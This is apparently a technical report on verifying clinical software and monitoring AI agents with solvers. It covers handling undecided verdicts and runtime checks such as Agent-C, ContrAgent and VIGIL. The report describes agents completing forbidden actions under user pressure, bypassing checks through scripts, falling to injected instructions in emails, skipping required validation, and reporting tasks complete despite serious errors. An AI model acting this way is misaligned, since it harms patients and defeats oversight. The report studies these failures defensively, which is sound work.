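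One could instead verify the verifier itself. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* describes this as close to infeasible for a mature neural network verifier, but verifying parts of one is manageable. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (Davis, Sha and colleagues, 2026) verifies the component of one tool that divides the inputs into regions. The proof does not cover the interchangeable routines that analyse each region.

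### What each defence leaves in place

| Defence | What it can catch | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Going through every case of a small instance without a solver | Errors in the encoding or the solver | Errors that appear only in larger instances, and misreadings shared by both programs |
| Running a second solver | A bug in one of the solvers | Errors in the encoding, and mistakes that both solvers make |
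| Checking a certificate | A wrong "unsatisfiable" | A query that does not express the intended question |
| Planting faults that the verifier must catch | A check that can never fail | Faults unlike the planted ones |

The first defence worked well in *Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?*, where the verifier and a search that used no solver agreed on all 832 test cases. The comparison also caught the timeout that the verifier had reported as "holds". But if the person who programmed both had misunderstood which rule takes priority, the verifier and the search would have agreed on the wrong answer.

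Two solvers can also share a mistake. SMT-LIB lets a formula define several abbreviations at once, none of which may refer to another in the same group. Suppose x is 5, and a group redefines x as 1 and defines y as x. Then y should be 5, because it refers to the old x. Philipp found that both Boolector 3.2.4 and Bitwuzla 0.9.1 would make it 1, which led to wrong "satisfiable" and wrong "unsatisfiable" answers. Bitwuzla grew out of Boolector, so comparing the two would not have revealed the error. A separately developed solver is a better choice for comparison.

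Deliberately introducing a known fault tests every step from the rule to the printed verdict. In the tracker, restoring the faulty clean-up step should produce a violation after five events. If the bookkeeping variable "owed" wrongly becomes false at every closure, the verifier won't find that violation, which reveals the mistake.

In Philipp's project, the agents' tests for a trusted query parser missed 15 of 18 planted faults. Three of these could have led to false proofs, including one that swapped "greater than" with "greater than or equal to". In a clinical rule with a threshold of 160, that swap would change whether a patient whose blood pressure is exactly 160 is treated. Another planted fault made a checker print "verified" for every proof it rejected. The checker still passed its own formal verification, because the checker's proof did not cover the step that prints the result. The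 agents then added tests for the parser and extended the checker's proof to cover the choice of verdict.

### Does a proof only move the risk into the rule?

Even if all of these defences succeed, the rule itself could be wrong. Critics can therefore object that verification only moves risk from the software to the specification. Philipp concedes much of this, since nobody can prove that a specification matches what people intended. The Waymark researchers also name errors in the specification as the remaining risk. A physician on their team wrote the benchmark's safety rules, which they call illustrative because real contraindications and patient preferences often have exceptions.

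Even specifications that experts have used for years contain errors. Philipp found a misplaced parenthesis in SMT-LIB's definition of one arithmetic operation. Another passage, on converting bits to floating-point numbers, gave different results from Z3 on 12,867 inputs when read literally. A proof might even make things worse if clinicians are less willing to question a rule because it is called "verified".

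The reply is that a written rule is easier to inspect and test than the software it governs. Any paediatrician can dispute a rule that a feverish infant with a high-risk marker must not go home, but few could find the same mistake in the code. Moving the risk from the code to the rule is useful if people are more likely to find errors in the rule.

There is some evidence that reviewers can find errors in a specification, though not quickly. One of Philipp's specifications, which describes how a program verifier's internal language behaves, failed four of its six independent reviews, while the automatic validation reported full success every time. In the fourth round, a reviewer constructed a false proof that passed every check. The reviewers supported their objections with counterexamples, which the project kept as permanent tests. That specification was far more technical than most clinical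 rules, but its history suggests that a single review is not enough.

Past incidents are good tests of clinical rules. For example, the VA's lost orders satisfy the rule "every signed order reaches a queue", because they did reach a queue, though nobody was reading it. A reviewer who checks the rule against that incident will see that the rule has to require something else, such as a member of staff acting on the order within two days.

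The reply is weaker when the specification is nearly as long as the software, or when the same language model wrote both. It also does not help with rules that nobody wrote. For example, testing Vancomycert's upper limit on the concentration would not reveal that a lower limit is missing. To find missing rules, a team has to start from the ways a patient could be harmed and ask which rule prevents each one.

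## What to do when the verifier cannot decide

People use the word "unknown" for four different situations, and each needs its own report and its own remedy:

| Situation | Example of a correct report | What can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The solver ran out of time or cannot handle the formula | "Not decided: solver stopped after 30 seconds" | More time, another solver or a different encoding |
| A bounded search found nothing, but k-induction gave no proof for longer traces | "No violation in the first ten visits; later visits not decided" | A larger k or an invariant |
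| The patient's record lacks a fact that matters | "Cannot tell: no collection time for the repeat lactate" | Finding the missing fact |
| The deadline is still ahead | "Pending: repeat lactate due by 14:00" | Waiting |

The first two situations concern the model of the software and mostly arise before deployment, while the other two concern a single patient. If a hospital's software shows the same "unknown" for all four, staff cannot tell whether to call an engineer, look for a missing form or wait.

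### When the solver gives up

Solvers usually report a reason with the answer "unknown". cvc5's manual page *UnknownExplanation* lists limits on time, memory and other resources, unsupported features, and incomplete theories, where the solver's methods do not settle every formula in the theory. More time may help if the solver reached a time limit, but not if the theory is incomplete.

The stated reason can also mislead. A note in Libre-Chip's copy of the Z3 repository describes a fault in Z3's parallel mode. On one problem, Z3 kept rechecking the same part until it reached the 20-second limit, when it should have stopped and reported an incomplete theory. The loop occurred because the coordinating code had no way to finish with "unknown". Raising the time limit would only have prolonged it.

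A timeout is not evidence for or against the rule. *Quokka* examines 50 timeouts by hand and describes one in which the solver ran out of time on an invariant that was correct and trivial to prove. *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification* (Evans, Hansen and Shorter, 2026) studies queries from three kinds of software and finds that versions of the same code with the same meaning can differ greatly in solving time, and that the problem is worse for queries that are already slow.

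It is therefore worth trying another solver or proof method before abstaining. In *Verifying Floating-Point Programs in Stainless* (2026), three solvers each had two to five minutes per proof condition, and at least one of them solved almost every condition. *LLM2Cert* gives its solvers 30 seconds, then passes any unresolved statement to a language-model agent that attempts a proof in Lean. The agent must prove the statement unchanged, because otherwise it might weaken the statement and prove something less useful.

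### The timeout that counted as a pass

A single line of code is enough to cause the error in *Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?*, where the verifier briefly reported a timeout as "holds":

```
return "violated" if result == sat else "holds"
```

The line works as long as the solver answers "sat" or "unsat". When it answers "unknown", the line returns "holds".

The study's soundness measure exposed the error by comparing verdicts with independently established answers. But this comparison reveals the error only when the rule is broken, because a timeout reported as "holds" looks correct if the rule does hold. In CIV-Bench, 612 of the 832 test cases contain a violation, so there were many chances to detect the error. A hospital whose rules nearly all hold could use the faulty line for years without noticing.

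Safer code requires specific evidence for each definite verdict and treats everything else as undecided. For a bounded search combined with k-induction, it can be this short:

```
def verdict(base, step):
    if base == sat:
        return "violated"
    if base == unsat and step == unsat:
        return "holds"
    return "undecided"
```

If a later version of the solver introduces a new kind of answer, this function will return "undecided". A crash never reaches the function, so the code that calls it must treat a crash as undecided too. Developers can test all of this by replacing the solver with a dummy that always answers "unknown". Every rule should then come out undecided. (The corrected verifier abstained on none of the 832 cases, so the benchmark alone would hardly have exercised this path.)

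The prescribing software can make the same mistake if it proceeds whenever the verdict is not "violated", because an undecided check then allows the prescription. It should proceed only if the verdict is "holds", or follow an explicit policy for undecided cases. Summaries should also report undecided checks, because "no violations found in 100 rules" is true even if ten of them timed out. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026), a method for specifying and testing AI agents, counts an indeterminate result as a failure for safety rules. For quality rules, it leaves such results out of the pass rate and reports them separately.

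### A repeat lactate with no collection time

Missing patient data needs a different method, because the solver can return a result for every query without settling the clinical question. The rule about repeating a lactate test has a real counterpart in SEP-1, a US quality measure for sepsis care. According to *Complex Sepsis Presentations, SEP-1 Compliance, and Outcomes*, a patient with severe sepsis needs a repeat test within six hours if the first result is above 2.0 mmol/L. The six hours start when the patient meets the last of the criteria for severe sepsis. IPRO's data guide for sepsis reporting in New York has separate entries for the repeat test and its date and time, so a record can contain one without the other.

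Suppose that a patient meets the criteria at 08:00, which puts the deadline at 14:00. A nurse draws the first sample at 08:30, and the result is 3.1. The record also contains a repeat result of 2.2, filed at 14:20, but no collection time. The nurse must have drawn the second sample after 08:30 and no later than 14:20. In minutes after midnight, the two queries are:

```
(declare-const drawn Int)
(assert (and (< 510 drawn) (<= drawn 860)))

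(push 1)
(assert (<= drawn 840))     ; is compliance possible?
(check-sat)
(pop 1)

(push 1)
(assert (> drawn 840))      ; is a violation possible?
(check-sat)
(pop 1)
```

Both return "sat". The nurse could have drawn the blood at 10:00, which is in time, or at 14:10, which is too late. The two answers together determine the report:

| Is compliance possible? | Is a violation possible? | Report |
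|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The rule was followed |
| No | Yes | The rule was broken |
| Yes | Yes | The record does not settle the question |
| No | No | The recorded facts contradict one another |

If either query times out, the report should say that the solver did not decide, and should not blame the record.

A missing fact does not always matter. If the laboratory logged the sample's arrival at 13:55, the second query becomes unsatisfiable, so the rule was followed even though nobody knows exactly when the nurse drew the blood. Records often contain such evidence. ONC's *Request for clarification on Hybrid Measure labs dates/times*, a question submitted to the US health IT office, lists several times for a single test, including when staff drew the blood, when they charted the draw, and when the result came back. If staff never chart a draw in advance, the draw happened no later than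 the time they charted it.

The last row of the table covers conflicting entries. If a nurse's note gives 13:58 and the laboratory gives 14:03, a formula that treats both as facts has no solution, so neither query can succeed. Someone has to decide which source takes priority. The Quality Reporting Center, which answers hospitals' questions about a Medicare reporting programme, advised using the laboratory's time for a first lactate test recorded at 13:00 in the nurse's notes and 13:05 in the laboratory report. Applying the same priority here would make the repeat test three minutes late.

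Song distinguishes a search that worked and found nothing from one that failed. A missing repeat lactate result shows that nobody did the test only if the laboratory database includes every test, and a ward device may store its results elsewhere. If the search failed, the formula should leave open whether anyone did the test. Song's method requires an agent to abstain or involve a person whenever a required item is missing. The two queries allow fewer abstentions because they detect when the missing item can't change the answer.

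The same test works before a deadline, with future events as the unknowns. At 11:00, with no repeat test yet, compliance and violation are both possible, so the rule is pending. A draw at noon would satisfy it. If there is no entry by 14:01, the monitor should report "no draw recorded by the deadline" and prompt someone to check, because the nurse may have drawn the blood at 13:50 and not charted it yet.

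SEP-1 is an all-or-nothing measure, so it is important to query the whole bundle of required steps. If the antibiotics were late, the bundle failed no matter when the nurse drew the second sample, so nobody needs to search for that missing time to establish the failure.

Amazon sells a version of the two-query test in its Bedrock cloud service for checking language models' answers against written rules. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* describes a result called "SATISFIABLE", which comes with one scenario in which the answer is true and another in which it is false. In the guide's example policy, full-time employees with more than 12 months' service can take parental leave. If someone says only that they work full time, the answer "yes, you are eligible" would be true if they had 18 months' service and false if they had six. The name is confusing because "satisfiable" here means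 undecided, whereas in a search for violations it means the solver found one. A formula too complex to process gets a separate result.

### How VERDICT treats unresolved facts

VERDICT, a research system that matches patients to clinical trials, shows what happens when a tool asks only one of the two questions. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes how it works. A language model turns the trial's entry criteria into a formula and extracts the relevant facts from the patient's record. Each fact has one of three labels:

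- "Observed" facts have evidence in the record.
- "Imputed" facts come from a stated policy, such as assuming that a patient has no heart failure if the record does not mention it.
- "Unresolved" facts have neither, and the formula leaves them open.

The solver then looks for values of the unresolved facts that satisfy all the criteria. The verdict is "eligible" if it finds some and "ineligible" otherwise. Because there is no third verdict, "eligible" means "not ruled out".

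One test case was a 65-year-old man with a suspected blood clot in the lung after a hip replacement. The trial required several heart tests and a scan confirming the clot. His record confirmed only that he was old enough and that the pregnancy exclusions did not apply. VERDICT classified him as eligible and listed 12 items to confirm at the first visit. Another system, given the same record, treated the missing tests as failed criteria and classified him as ineligible. A second query would have shown that both outcomes were possible.

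VERDICT's choice is sensible for recruitment, because trial staff will notice a patient wrongly called eligible, but probably nobody will look again at one wrongly called ineligible. The same choice would be dangerous for a safety rule, because the repeat lactate without a recorded time would count as on time.

Missing information was also the main source of disagreement with the benchmark's labels. VERDICT differed from them on 59 of 363 patient-trial pairs. Of these differences, 31 came from how it filled in facts that the record did not mention, and ten came from misreading the text. In a separate audit of 32 pairs, chosen to include many disagreements, a clinician at first disagreed with the reference label on 15. After seeing the reasoning behind the labels, the clinician judged both readings defensible in ten of the 15, an ambiguity that a yes-or-no label cannot record.

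A stated policy at least makes the choice visible and consistent. When the researchers gave the same kind of policy to language models that decided eligibility directly, the models reached the required decision in only 71 to 81 per cent of cases, even when the policy had already been applied to each criterion. The researchers also warn that the policy is a value judgment. Patients who change doctors often, speak another language or lack insurance tend to have less complete records, so a strict policy would exclude more of them.

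VERDICT's way of reporting missing facts is useful beyond trials. When a number is missing, it reports the requirement the number must meet instead of the value the solver happened to pick. Clinical software should likewise ask a nurse "Did you draw the second sample by 14:00?", which is easier to answer than "When did you draw it?". But VERDICT's list of assumptions can include facts that don't affect the verdict, because the solver assigns a value to everything. Software should remove these before asking anyone to look them up.

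### When a language model declines to answer

A language model can also abstain, but typically because some measure of its confidence is too low rather than because it lacks a proof, and that measure can be wrong.

Amazon's service can produce both kinds of abstention. Several language models translate a text into logic, and the confidence score is the share of them that agree. If agreement falls below a chosen threshold, the service reports an ambiguous translation. As with VERIMED's repeated translations, agreement doesn't guarantee that the translation is correct. AWS warns that lowering the threshold yields more definite results but also more wrong ones. Giving a sound solver more time doesn't carry this risk, because a proof is equally valid however long it takes to find.

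The two kinds of abstention should therefore be counted separately. If a model that extracts facts from notes becomes more willing to guess, total abstentions will fall and the system will look better, even though more of the solver's answers will be based on wrong facts. The overconfident systems in CliniCARE-Bench suggest that this risk is real.

### What happens to the patient in the meantime

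When the verifier abstains, the software can block the action, allow it with a warning, send the case to a clinician, or fall back to a simpler rule. Which is safest depends on what happens to the patient if the action does not go ahead. If the verifier cannot decide whether a feverish infant may go home, blocking the discharge keeps the infant under observation, but blocking an uncertain antibiotic dose for a patient with sepsis leaves the infection untreated. *Design and Implementation of a Real-time Monitoring Platform for Optimal Sepsis Care* cites a study that linked each hour of delay in completing the sepsis bundle to a 4 per cent increase in risk-adjusted hospital mortality.

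A randomised trial has shown that blocking can cause harmful delays even when the rule is sound. In *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction*, Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) tested an alert that made it very hard to prescribe the blood thinner warfarin together with a common antibiotic. The alert prevented many more of these prescriptions than usual practice, but the trial ended early because four patients had received one of the two drugs late. The case for blocking is weaker when the verifier has failed to finish and has found nothing wrong, because the alert in the trial responded to a known interaction.

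For urgent treatment, a simpler rule is often the best fallback. Suppose the full rule adjusts an antibiotic dose to the patient's kidney function, and the kidney test result is not back yet. For many antibiotics, the first dose is the same whatever the kidney function, so the fallback could allow one standard dose and require the test result before the second. This fallback does not need the missing result, and the solver can verify it in advance. The insulin app GlucOS similarly uses a simple formula when its neural network outputs too high a dose, because stopping insulin altogether could be dangerous.

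A warning is appropriate when the possible harm is small and a clinician can easily undo the action. It should name the missing fact, because "safety check incomplete" doesn't tell the clinician what to check. Sending the case to a clinician is appropriate when the decision can wait, somebody is available to review it, and the software specifies what happens if nobody responds. Otherwise the case may sit unread in a queue, as the VA's lost orders did.

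The hospital should choose the fallback for each rule before deployment, with clinicians involved. A programmer who has to pick one default for all rules will probably choose to block, because blocking looks cautious.

### How much review abstentions create

Suppose that a hospital runs 2,000 checks a day, the verifier abstains on 1 per cent of them, and each abstention takes a clinician five minutes to review:

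2,000 × 0.01 × 5 minutes = 100 minutes a day.

One person can manage that alongside other work. At 5 per cent, the load is 500 minutes, which is more than an eight-hour shift. The average also doesn't show when cases arrive. If most of the 20 daily cases arrive during the morning round, the last one may wait over an hour.

Reviewers also pay less attention when most cases turn out to be harmless. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed the research and found that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of alerts. Many of those overrides were justified, but clinicians who are used to dismissing alerts can easily dismiss an important one. Abstentions may be even easier to dismiss, because an abstention doesn't mean that the verifier found a problem.

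The most effective remedy is to remove the causes. If 15 of the 20 daily cases lack a collection time because one ward's device does not transmit it, repairing the connection saves 75 minutes a day. The verifier can decide other cases once the software uses the laboratory's arrival times or tries a second solver. Timeouts in proofs about the rules themselves should go to the engineers before deployment, not to the clinicians' queue.

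Song proposes tracking avoidable abstentions, where the evidence was available, separately from appropriate ones, where it was missing or out of date. Limiting avoidable abstentions, with the limit based on reviewers' capacity, prevents an AI agent from passing its safety tests by referring everything to a person. Appropriate abstentions need no limit, but a sudden rise in them often means a data source has failed.

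## Checking an AI system's outputs and actions during care

Nobody can yet prove in advance what a language-model agent will do in every situation. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, therefore describes checks during use as a complement to proof. Such a runtime check has four steps:

1. **Record the trace.** The check keeps a list of the agent's actions so far, with the inputs and output of each.
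2. **Receive a proposal.** The agent proposes its next action in a fixed format, such as "order drug d for patient p". Nothing has happened yet.
3. **Compare it with the rules.** The check adds the proposal to the trace and asks whether the longer trace can still satisfy every rule.
4. **Execute, reject or escalate.** If it can, the software carries out the action and records the output. If not, the agent gets the reason and may try something else, or a person takes over.

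The second step is to separate an agent's proposals from their execution. *A Safety-Bounded SDC-to-MCP Gateway for Medical AI Agents* (2026) describes a gateway between AI agents and medical devices that separates the request in ordinary language, the structured proposal and the executed operation. Its developers have built only the first two stages, so an agent can propose a change to a device but cannot make one.

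### Asking whether the rules can still hold

Agent-C, which Kamath and colleagues presented in December 2025, is the clearest design that uses a solver for the third step. Its two main kinds of rule are "before", which requires an earlier action, and "after", which requires a later one. For each proposed action, the solver Z3 receives the formula

(trace so far) ∧ (proposed action) ∧ (all rules).

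The formula leaves the rest of the trace open, so "satisfiable" means that at least one continuation obeys all the rules, and Agent-C allows the action. In a search for violations, "satisfiable" would instead mean that the solver had found a violation. Such a search would reject nearly every action here, because almost any unfinished trace could still break a rule later.

Agent-C allows an action only if the Z3 solver returns "satisfiable". If Z3 reaches its two-minute time limit, Agent-C rejects the action. Because the queries are incremental, Z3 reuses its work on the earlier part of the trace.

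A clinical rule in the style of Agent-C could require an allergy check before every medication order:

```
before(
  order_drug(patient=p, drug=d), True,
  f:read_allergies(patient=q),
  q == p &&
  output(f) != "Error: record unavailable" &&
  state(allergy_conflict(p, d)) == false
)
```

The first line inside the brackets names the action that the rule guards, and "True" applies the rule to every such order. The next line names the action that must come first. The last three lines require that the agent read the right patient's allergies, that the reading succeeded and that the drug does not conflict with them. "State" calls a read-only function, supplied by the hospital, that looks up the current record when the agent proposes the order. Here is how the check would handle a patient who is allergic to penicillin:

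| Proposed action | Solver's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Order amoxicillin | Unsatisfiable | Rejected, because the agent has not read the allergies |
| Read the allergies | Satisfiable | Executed, with the output "penicillin" |
| Order amoxicillin | Unsatisfiable | Rejected, because the drug conflicts with the allergy |
| Order doxycycline | Satisfiable | Executed |

The third row depends on a function that classifies amoxicillin as a penicillin. The solver takes that function's output as true, so it cannot correct a wrong classification. A reading of any age satisfies "before", just as an event of any age satisfies "once" without a time window. A 24-hour limit would need another function that returns the age of the last reading.

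Looking for a continuation lets the solver catch conflicts between rules before they cause harm. Suppose one rule requires a blood test after the agent starts a patient on lithium, and another forbids ordering blood tests once a patient has declined them. Starting lithium for a patient who has declined doesn't immediately break either rule, but no continuation can satisfy both, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable" and Agent-C rejects the order. A monitor that checks each rule separately would allow it. However, the solver checks only the formula, so if a patient had not declined blood tests, it would allow the lithium order even if the laboratory were closed for a week.

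An "after" rule stays pending until the agent takes the required action. When the agent tries to finish, Agent-C adds an event that marks the end of the trace and runs the solver again. If a required action is still missing, the session ends in an error state. Kamath and colleagues prove that every session that ends normally obeys the rules, but the proof does not cover sessions that end in an error, where the patient may still not have had a required test.

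### Results on retail and airline tasks

The tests of Agent-C involved no clinical tasks. Kamath and colleagues used 115 retail and 50 airline tasks from an existing benchmark, plus 34 of their own in which a user presses the agent to do something forbidden. Over all 199 tasks, the share in which the agent followed the rules rose from 77.4 to 100 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7 to 100 per cent for GPT-5. On the ordinary tasks, the agents also succeeded slightly more often:

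| Model and task | Followed the rules, alone | Followed the rules, with Agent-C | Succeeded, alone | Succeeded, with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 100% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 100% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 100% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 100% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

The restriction improves success partly because a task counts as a success only if the agent also followed the rules. Without Agent-C, an agent that skips an identity check fails the task even if the customer gets the right refund. Agent-C rejects the action and gives the agent the reason, so the agent can do the check.

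The difference was largest when users pushed for forbidden actions. In the retail version of these tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without Agent-C followed the rules in 24 per cent of cases and completed the harmful action in 29 per cent. With Agent-C, neither model caused any harm. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may break fewer rules on their own.

A check that rejects every forbidden action should score 100 per cent. The score shows that Agent-C enforces the rules it receives, but not that those rules are complete.

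Rejected actions add delay because the model has to generate new ones. If the model's weights are open, Agent-C can discard just the faulty action and continue from there. For hosted models, it has to send the whole prompt again. In a comparison on a small open model, discarding just the faulty action used up to 40 per cent fewer input tokens and 54 per cent fewer output tokens than resending the prompt.

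### Actions and facts outside the check

A runtime check protects a patient only from actions that pass through it. If an agent can bypass the check by writing to the database through a script, or if a nurse gives a drug by hand, the check cannot block the action. It may also miss harmful messages to a patient, because a message may not count as an action. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) tested their system, ContrAgent, on recorded attacks that hide instructions in emails and other documents. Of the attacks it missed, 82 per cent involved no harmful tool call. In some, the harm was in the agent's written reply.

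The check also depends on the facts in the record. If nobody has entered a patient's penicillin allergy, the rule above allows amoxicillin. Agent-C also assumes that no other process changes the data its rules use. In a hospital, a nurse might add an allergy after the solver approves an order but before the software saves it. The software should therefore lock the relevant part of the record during the check, or repeat the lookup when it saves the order.

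Even a complete log can be hard to interpret. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen et al., 2026) describes an agent that processes video for a self-driving car and must validate any estimate of the camera's motion before using it. The agent skipped this step but validated the final image, and a poorly designed monitor could mistake that for the required check. Similarly, a clinical agent could check the format of a discharge letter but not the kidney test result used to set the dose in it.

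Their system, VIGIL, therefore tracks which data each action produces and uses. Like Agent-C, it uses a solver to check the trace and can block an action. It explains each rejection using the contradictory statements in the solver's unsatisfiable core. On 152 labelled runs of AI agents, it detected 95.8 per cent of violations, and 89.6 per cent of its alarms were correct. Although the solver is exact, errors can arise when VIGIL derives its rules from written instructions and its events from raw logs.

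### Eleven rules for a radiology agent

The most informative clinical test so far is *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, a simulation study from October 2026. Radiologists at the Charité hospital in Berlin reviewed 48 synthetic cases, in which an agent had to record whether someone had communicated a finding, prepare a draft for a tumour board, or update a follow-up recommendation. For 43 of the cases, they added a version with one misleading document, such as a transfer letter that gave the wrong side for a collapsed lung.

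Six agents each worked through all 91 versions under three sets of safeguards, for a total of 1,638 episodes. The first set had only ordinary permissions, the second added 11 fixed rules, and the third also added a language model that compared each proposed entry with the sources. An error counted as high-severity if it could have immediate consequences for the patient's care.

| Safeguards | Episodes with a high-severity error | Change from permissions only (95% confidence interval) |
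|---|---|---|
| Permissions only | 19.4% | |
| 11 rules | 16.7% | −2.8 points (−6.1 to +0.5) |
| 11 rules and a language-model checker | 13.2% | −6.2 points (−9.5 to −3.0) |

The interval for the effect of the rules alone includes zero, so the rules may have made no difference overall. The choice of agent mattered more than the safeguards. With permissions only, Claude Sonnet 5.5 made a high-severity error in 7.3 per cent of episodes and GLM-5.3 in 27.1 per cent.

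The rules caught errors that were visible in the record's structure. In one case, a scan showed a blood clot in the lung, and nobody had told the referring doctor. The agent tried to record in the scan's summary that someone had communicated a different finding, from the previous day's X-ray. A rule blocked the entry because the cited report belonged to another examination. Without the rule, a reader might have thought that the doctor already knew about the clot.

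But the rules could not detect a plausible false statement. The transfer letter about the collapsed lung exists, belongs to the right patient and names the wrong side, so an agent can repeat the error, cite the letter and still satisfy all 11 rules. The agents usually read the misleading documents, and 58 per cent of the erroneous statements in these cases cited them. Even with both safeguards, 17.4 per cent of the episodes with misleading information ended in a high-severity error.

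The study's rules run as ordinary code, without a solver. A solver would not have helped, because every fact these rules use is known when the agent proposes an entry, so evaluating the rules directly gives the same answer. A new rule might help more. The researchers suggest flagging statements that conflict with another source, and a rule could require the agent to ask for clarification before recording a side if two documents disagree about it.

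Most of the blocks were unnecessary. With the rules alone, 71 of 196 blocks stopped a real error, and with the checker, 191 of 595 did. Half of the unnecessary blocks by the rules alone came from one rule, which rejects any claim about a status for which no check exists. The agents could revise each blocked action twice, so their overall success did not fall detectably. In a hospital, however, each unnecessary block could also take up a clinician's time.

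A high-severity error remained in 41 of the 170 episodes with at least one justified block, for example because the agent removed only the blocked claim and resubmitted the rest. More than half of all high-severity errors arose when the agent reported its task as complete, so the completion report is a good place for a stricter check, such as confirmation by a person.

### Checking a drafted report with a solver

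A solver can also check an AI system's text before a clinician relies on it. *Toward Guarantees for Clinical Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Formal Verification* applies this to chest X-ray reports that AI models draft in two parts. The "findings" describe the image, and the "impression" gives the diagnoses. The check works as follows:

1. A language model turns the findings into a list of yes/no facts, such as "blunted costophrenic angle" (a rounded corner at the base of the lung).
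2. A set of medical rules links findings to diagnoses. GPT-5.2 drafted these rules and clinicians corrected them.
3. For each diagnosis in the impression, Z3 looks for a case in which the findings and the rules are true but the diagnosis is false.

If the rules allow no case in which the findings are true and the diagnosis is false, the findings imply the diagnosis. Otherwise the diagnosis is unsupported, and the system removes it. The same check can reveal a missing diagnosis. For example, if the findings include a blunted angle and the rules infer fluid around the lung from it, an impression that omits the fluid is incomplete.

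The researchers tested seven AI models on five collections of X-rays, two of which have labels for the correct diagnoses. On those two, removing unsupported diagnoses raised precision (the share of stated diagnoses that were correct) by 0.2 to 17.8 percentage points, depending on the model and the collection. But it lowered recall (the share of true diagnoses that the report mentioned) by 1.0 to 9.2 points. The paper also reports an increase for every model in "soundness", which it defines as the share of stated diagnoses that the findings imply. Removing unsupported diagnoses should bring that share to 100 per cent, but the reported values are 93 to 98 per cent, so they must measure something else.

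The loss of recall is a problem because some of the deleted diagnoses were correct. The check treats any finding missing from the report as absent. If a model recognises pneumonia but does not describe the shadow on the lung, the solver classifies the pneumonia as unsupported and the system deletes the diagnosis. It would be safer to flag the diagnosis and let the radiologist decide.

The guarantee covers only the step from findings to diagnosis. If the model describes a shadow that isn't there, the solver can confirm a diagnosis that the patient doesn't have. The translation into logic can also fail. Experts checked 100 translations and found no errors, but with a sample of that size the true error rate could still be about 3 per cent. The check is also not temporal. To verify that fluid is "new", it would need the previous report as well.

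*A Verifiable Framework for Brain Tumor Classification* (Çifçi, Karataş and colleagues, 2026) used Z3 in a similar way to check a model that classifies single MRI images. The check flagged 1.2 to 2.9 per cent of the model's predictions. Most of these were borderline cases that the model had classified correctly, so the limits in the hand-written rules were probably too strict.

### How long a check takes

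ContrAgent, the system by Xiao and colleagues, keeps checks fast by not running a solver while the agent works. It uses the solver Z3 only in advance, to look for numerical contradictions between rules. After each event, it simplifies every rule and keeps only what is still required. For example, once the agent has read a patient's allergies, the rule "read the allergies before prescribing" is satisfied and needs no further checking. The time per action therefore does not grow with the length of the trace.

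They measured the delay before each action on a laptop, with three sets of tests for AI agents:

| Test | Number of rules | Median delay | Delay not exceeded in 99% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOPBench (written procedures) | 38 to 65 | 0.10 ms | 0.27 ms |
| AgentDojo (hidden instructions) | 8 to 14 | 0.16 ms | 0.93 ms |
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 43 | 0.59 ms | 1.38 ms |

They put the delay for checks that use another AI model at roughly 50 to 500 ms, though they measured only their own system. (Two of the three work at Sponsio Labs, which develops software of this kind.)

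SOPBench includes 40 healthcare tasks. ContrAgent raised the share of forbidden tasks that the agent correctly left undone from 48 to 100 per cent. The share of permitted tasks that the agent completed fell from 90 to 83 per cent, because it sometimes gave up after a rejected action when it could have tried again.

With the open model Qwen3-32B, an ordinary task took 480 seconds on average under Agent-C, compared with 333 seconds without any check. The extra 147 seconds include the time to generate new actions after a rejection, so the solver accounts for only part of them. For the X-ray reports, the Z3 solver took only milliseconds per query, and the language model that extracts the findings probably takes much longer.

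For most clinical rules about past events, a fast check without a solver is better. A solver is worth the extra time when rules can conflict over future actions, as in the lithium example, or when it is unclear whether a missing fact matters. Even then, a two-minute limit is too long for an urgent order, so a hospital would have to set a shorter one and apply its agreed fallback when the solver does not finish in time.

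### Why blocking cannot enforce a deadline

Suppose a patient receives a strong painkiller at 10:00, and a nurse must reassess their breathing within one hour. If nobody has done so by 11:00, the passing of time alone has broken the rule, and there is no action to block.

Research on enforcement makes this precise. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) shows that a monitor can enforce a rule such as "send nothing after reading this file" only if it can delete or control every action that might break the rule. *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (2024), which applies similar ideas to data protection law, sorts events by what a monitor can do with them:

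| The monitor can | Example on a ward |
|---|---|
| Observe the event | A nurse records a reassessment |
| Suppress the event | An agent orders a second dose |
| Cause the event | The software sends a reminder |

The monitor can detect a missed reassessment deadline and call for help, but it cannot guarantee that the reassessment happens, because it can only observe the reassessment, not cause it.

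The checks described so far may not detect a missed deadline, because they run when the agent acts. If the agent proposes nothing between 10:00 and 15:00, nothing triggers a check. Agent-C and VIGIL examine outstanding duties when the session ends, which could be days later for a patient in hospital. ContrAgent can also require a particular action as the agent's next step and reject everything else. That would be dangerous here, because the agent could not order oxygen until it had completed the reassessment.

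A deadline therefore needs a timer that runs independently of the agent, and a person who responds to it:

| Time | What the software does if no reassessment is on record |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | Starts the timer and assigns the task to a named nurse |
| 10:40 | Reminds the nurse |
| 10:50 | Alerts the nurse in charge |
| 11:00 | Records the missed deadline and calls a doctor |

This divides the original rule into two. The first, "if nobody has recorded a reassessment after 40 minutes, send a reminder", concerns only the software, so a solver can prove it in advance for a model that includes the timer. The second requires the nurse to reach the patient in time, which depends on staffing.

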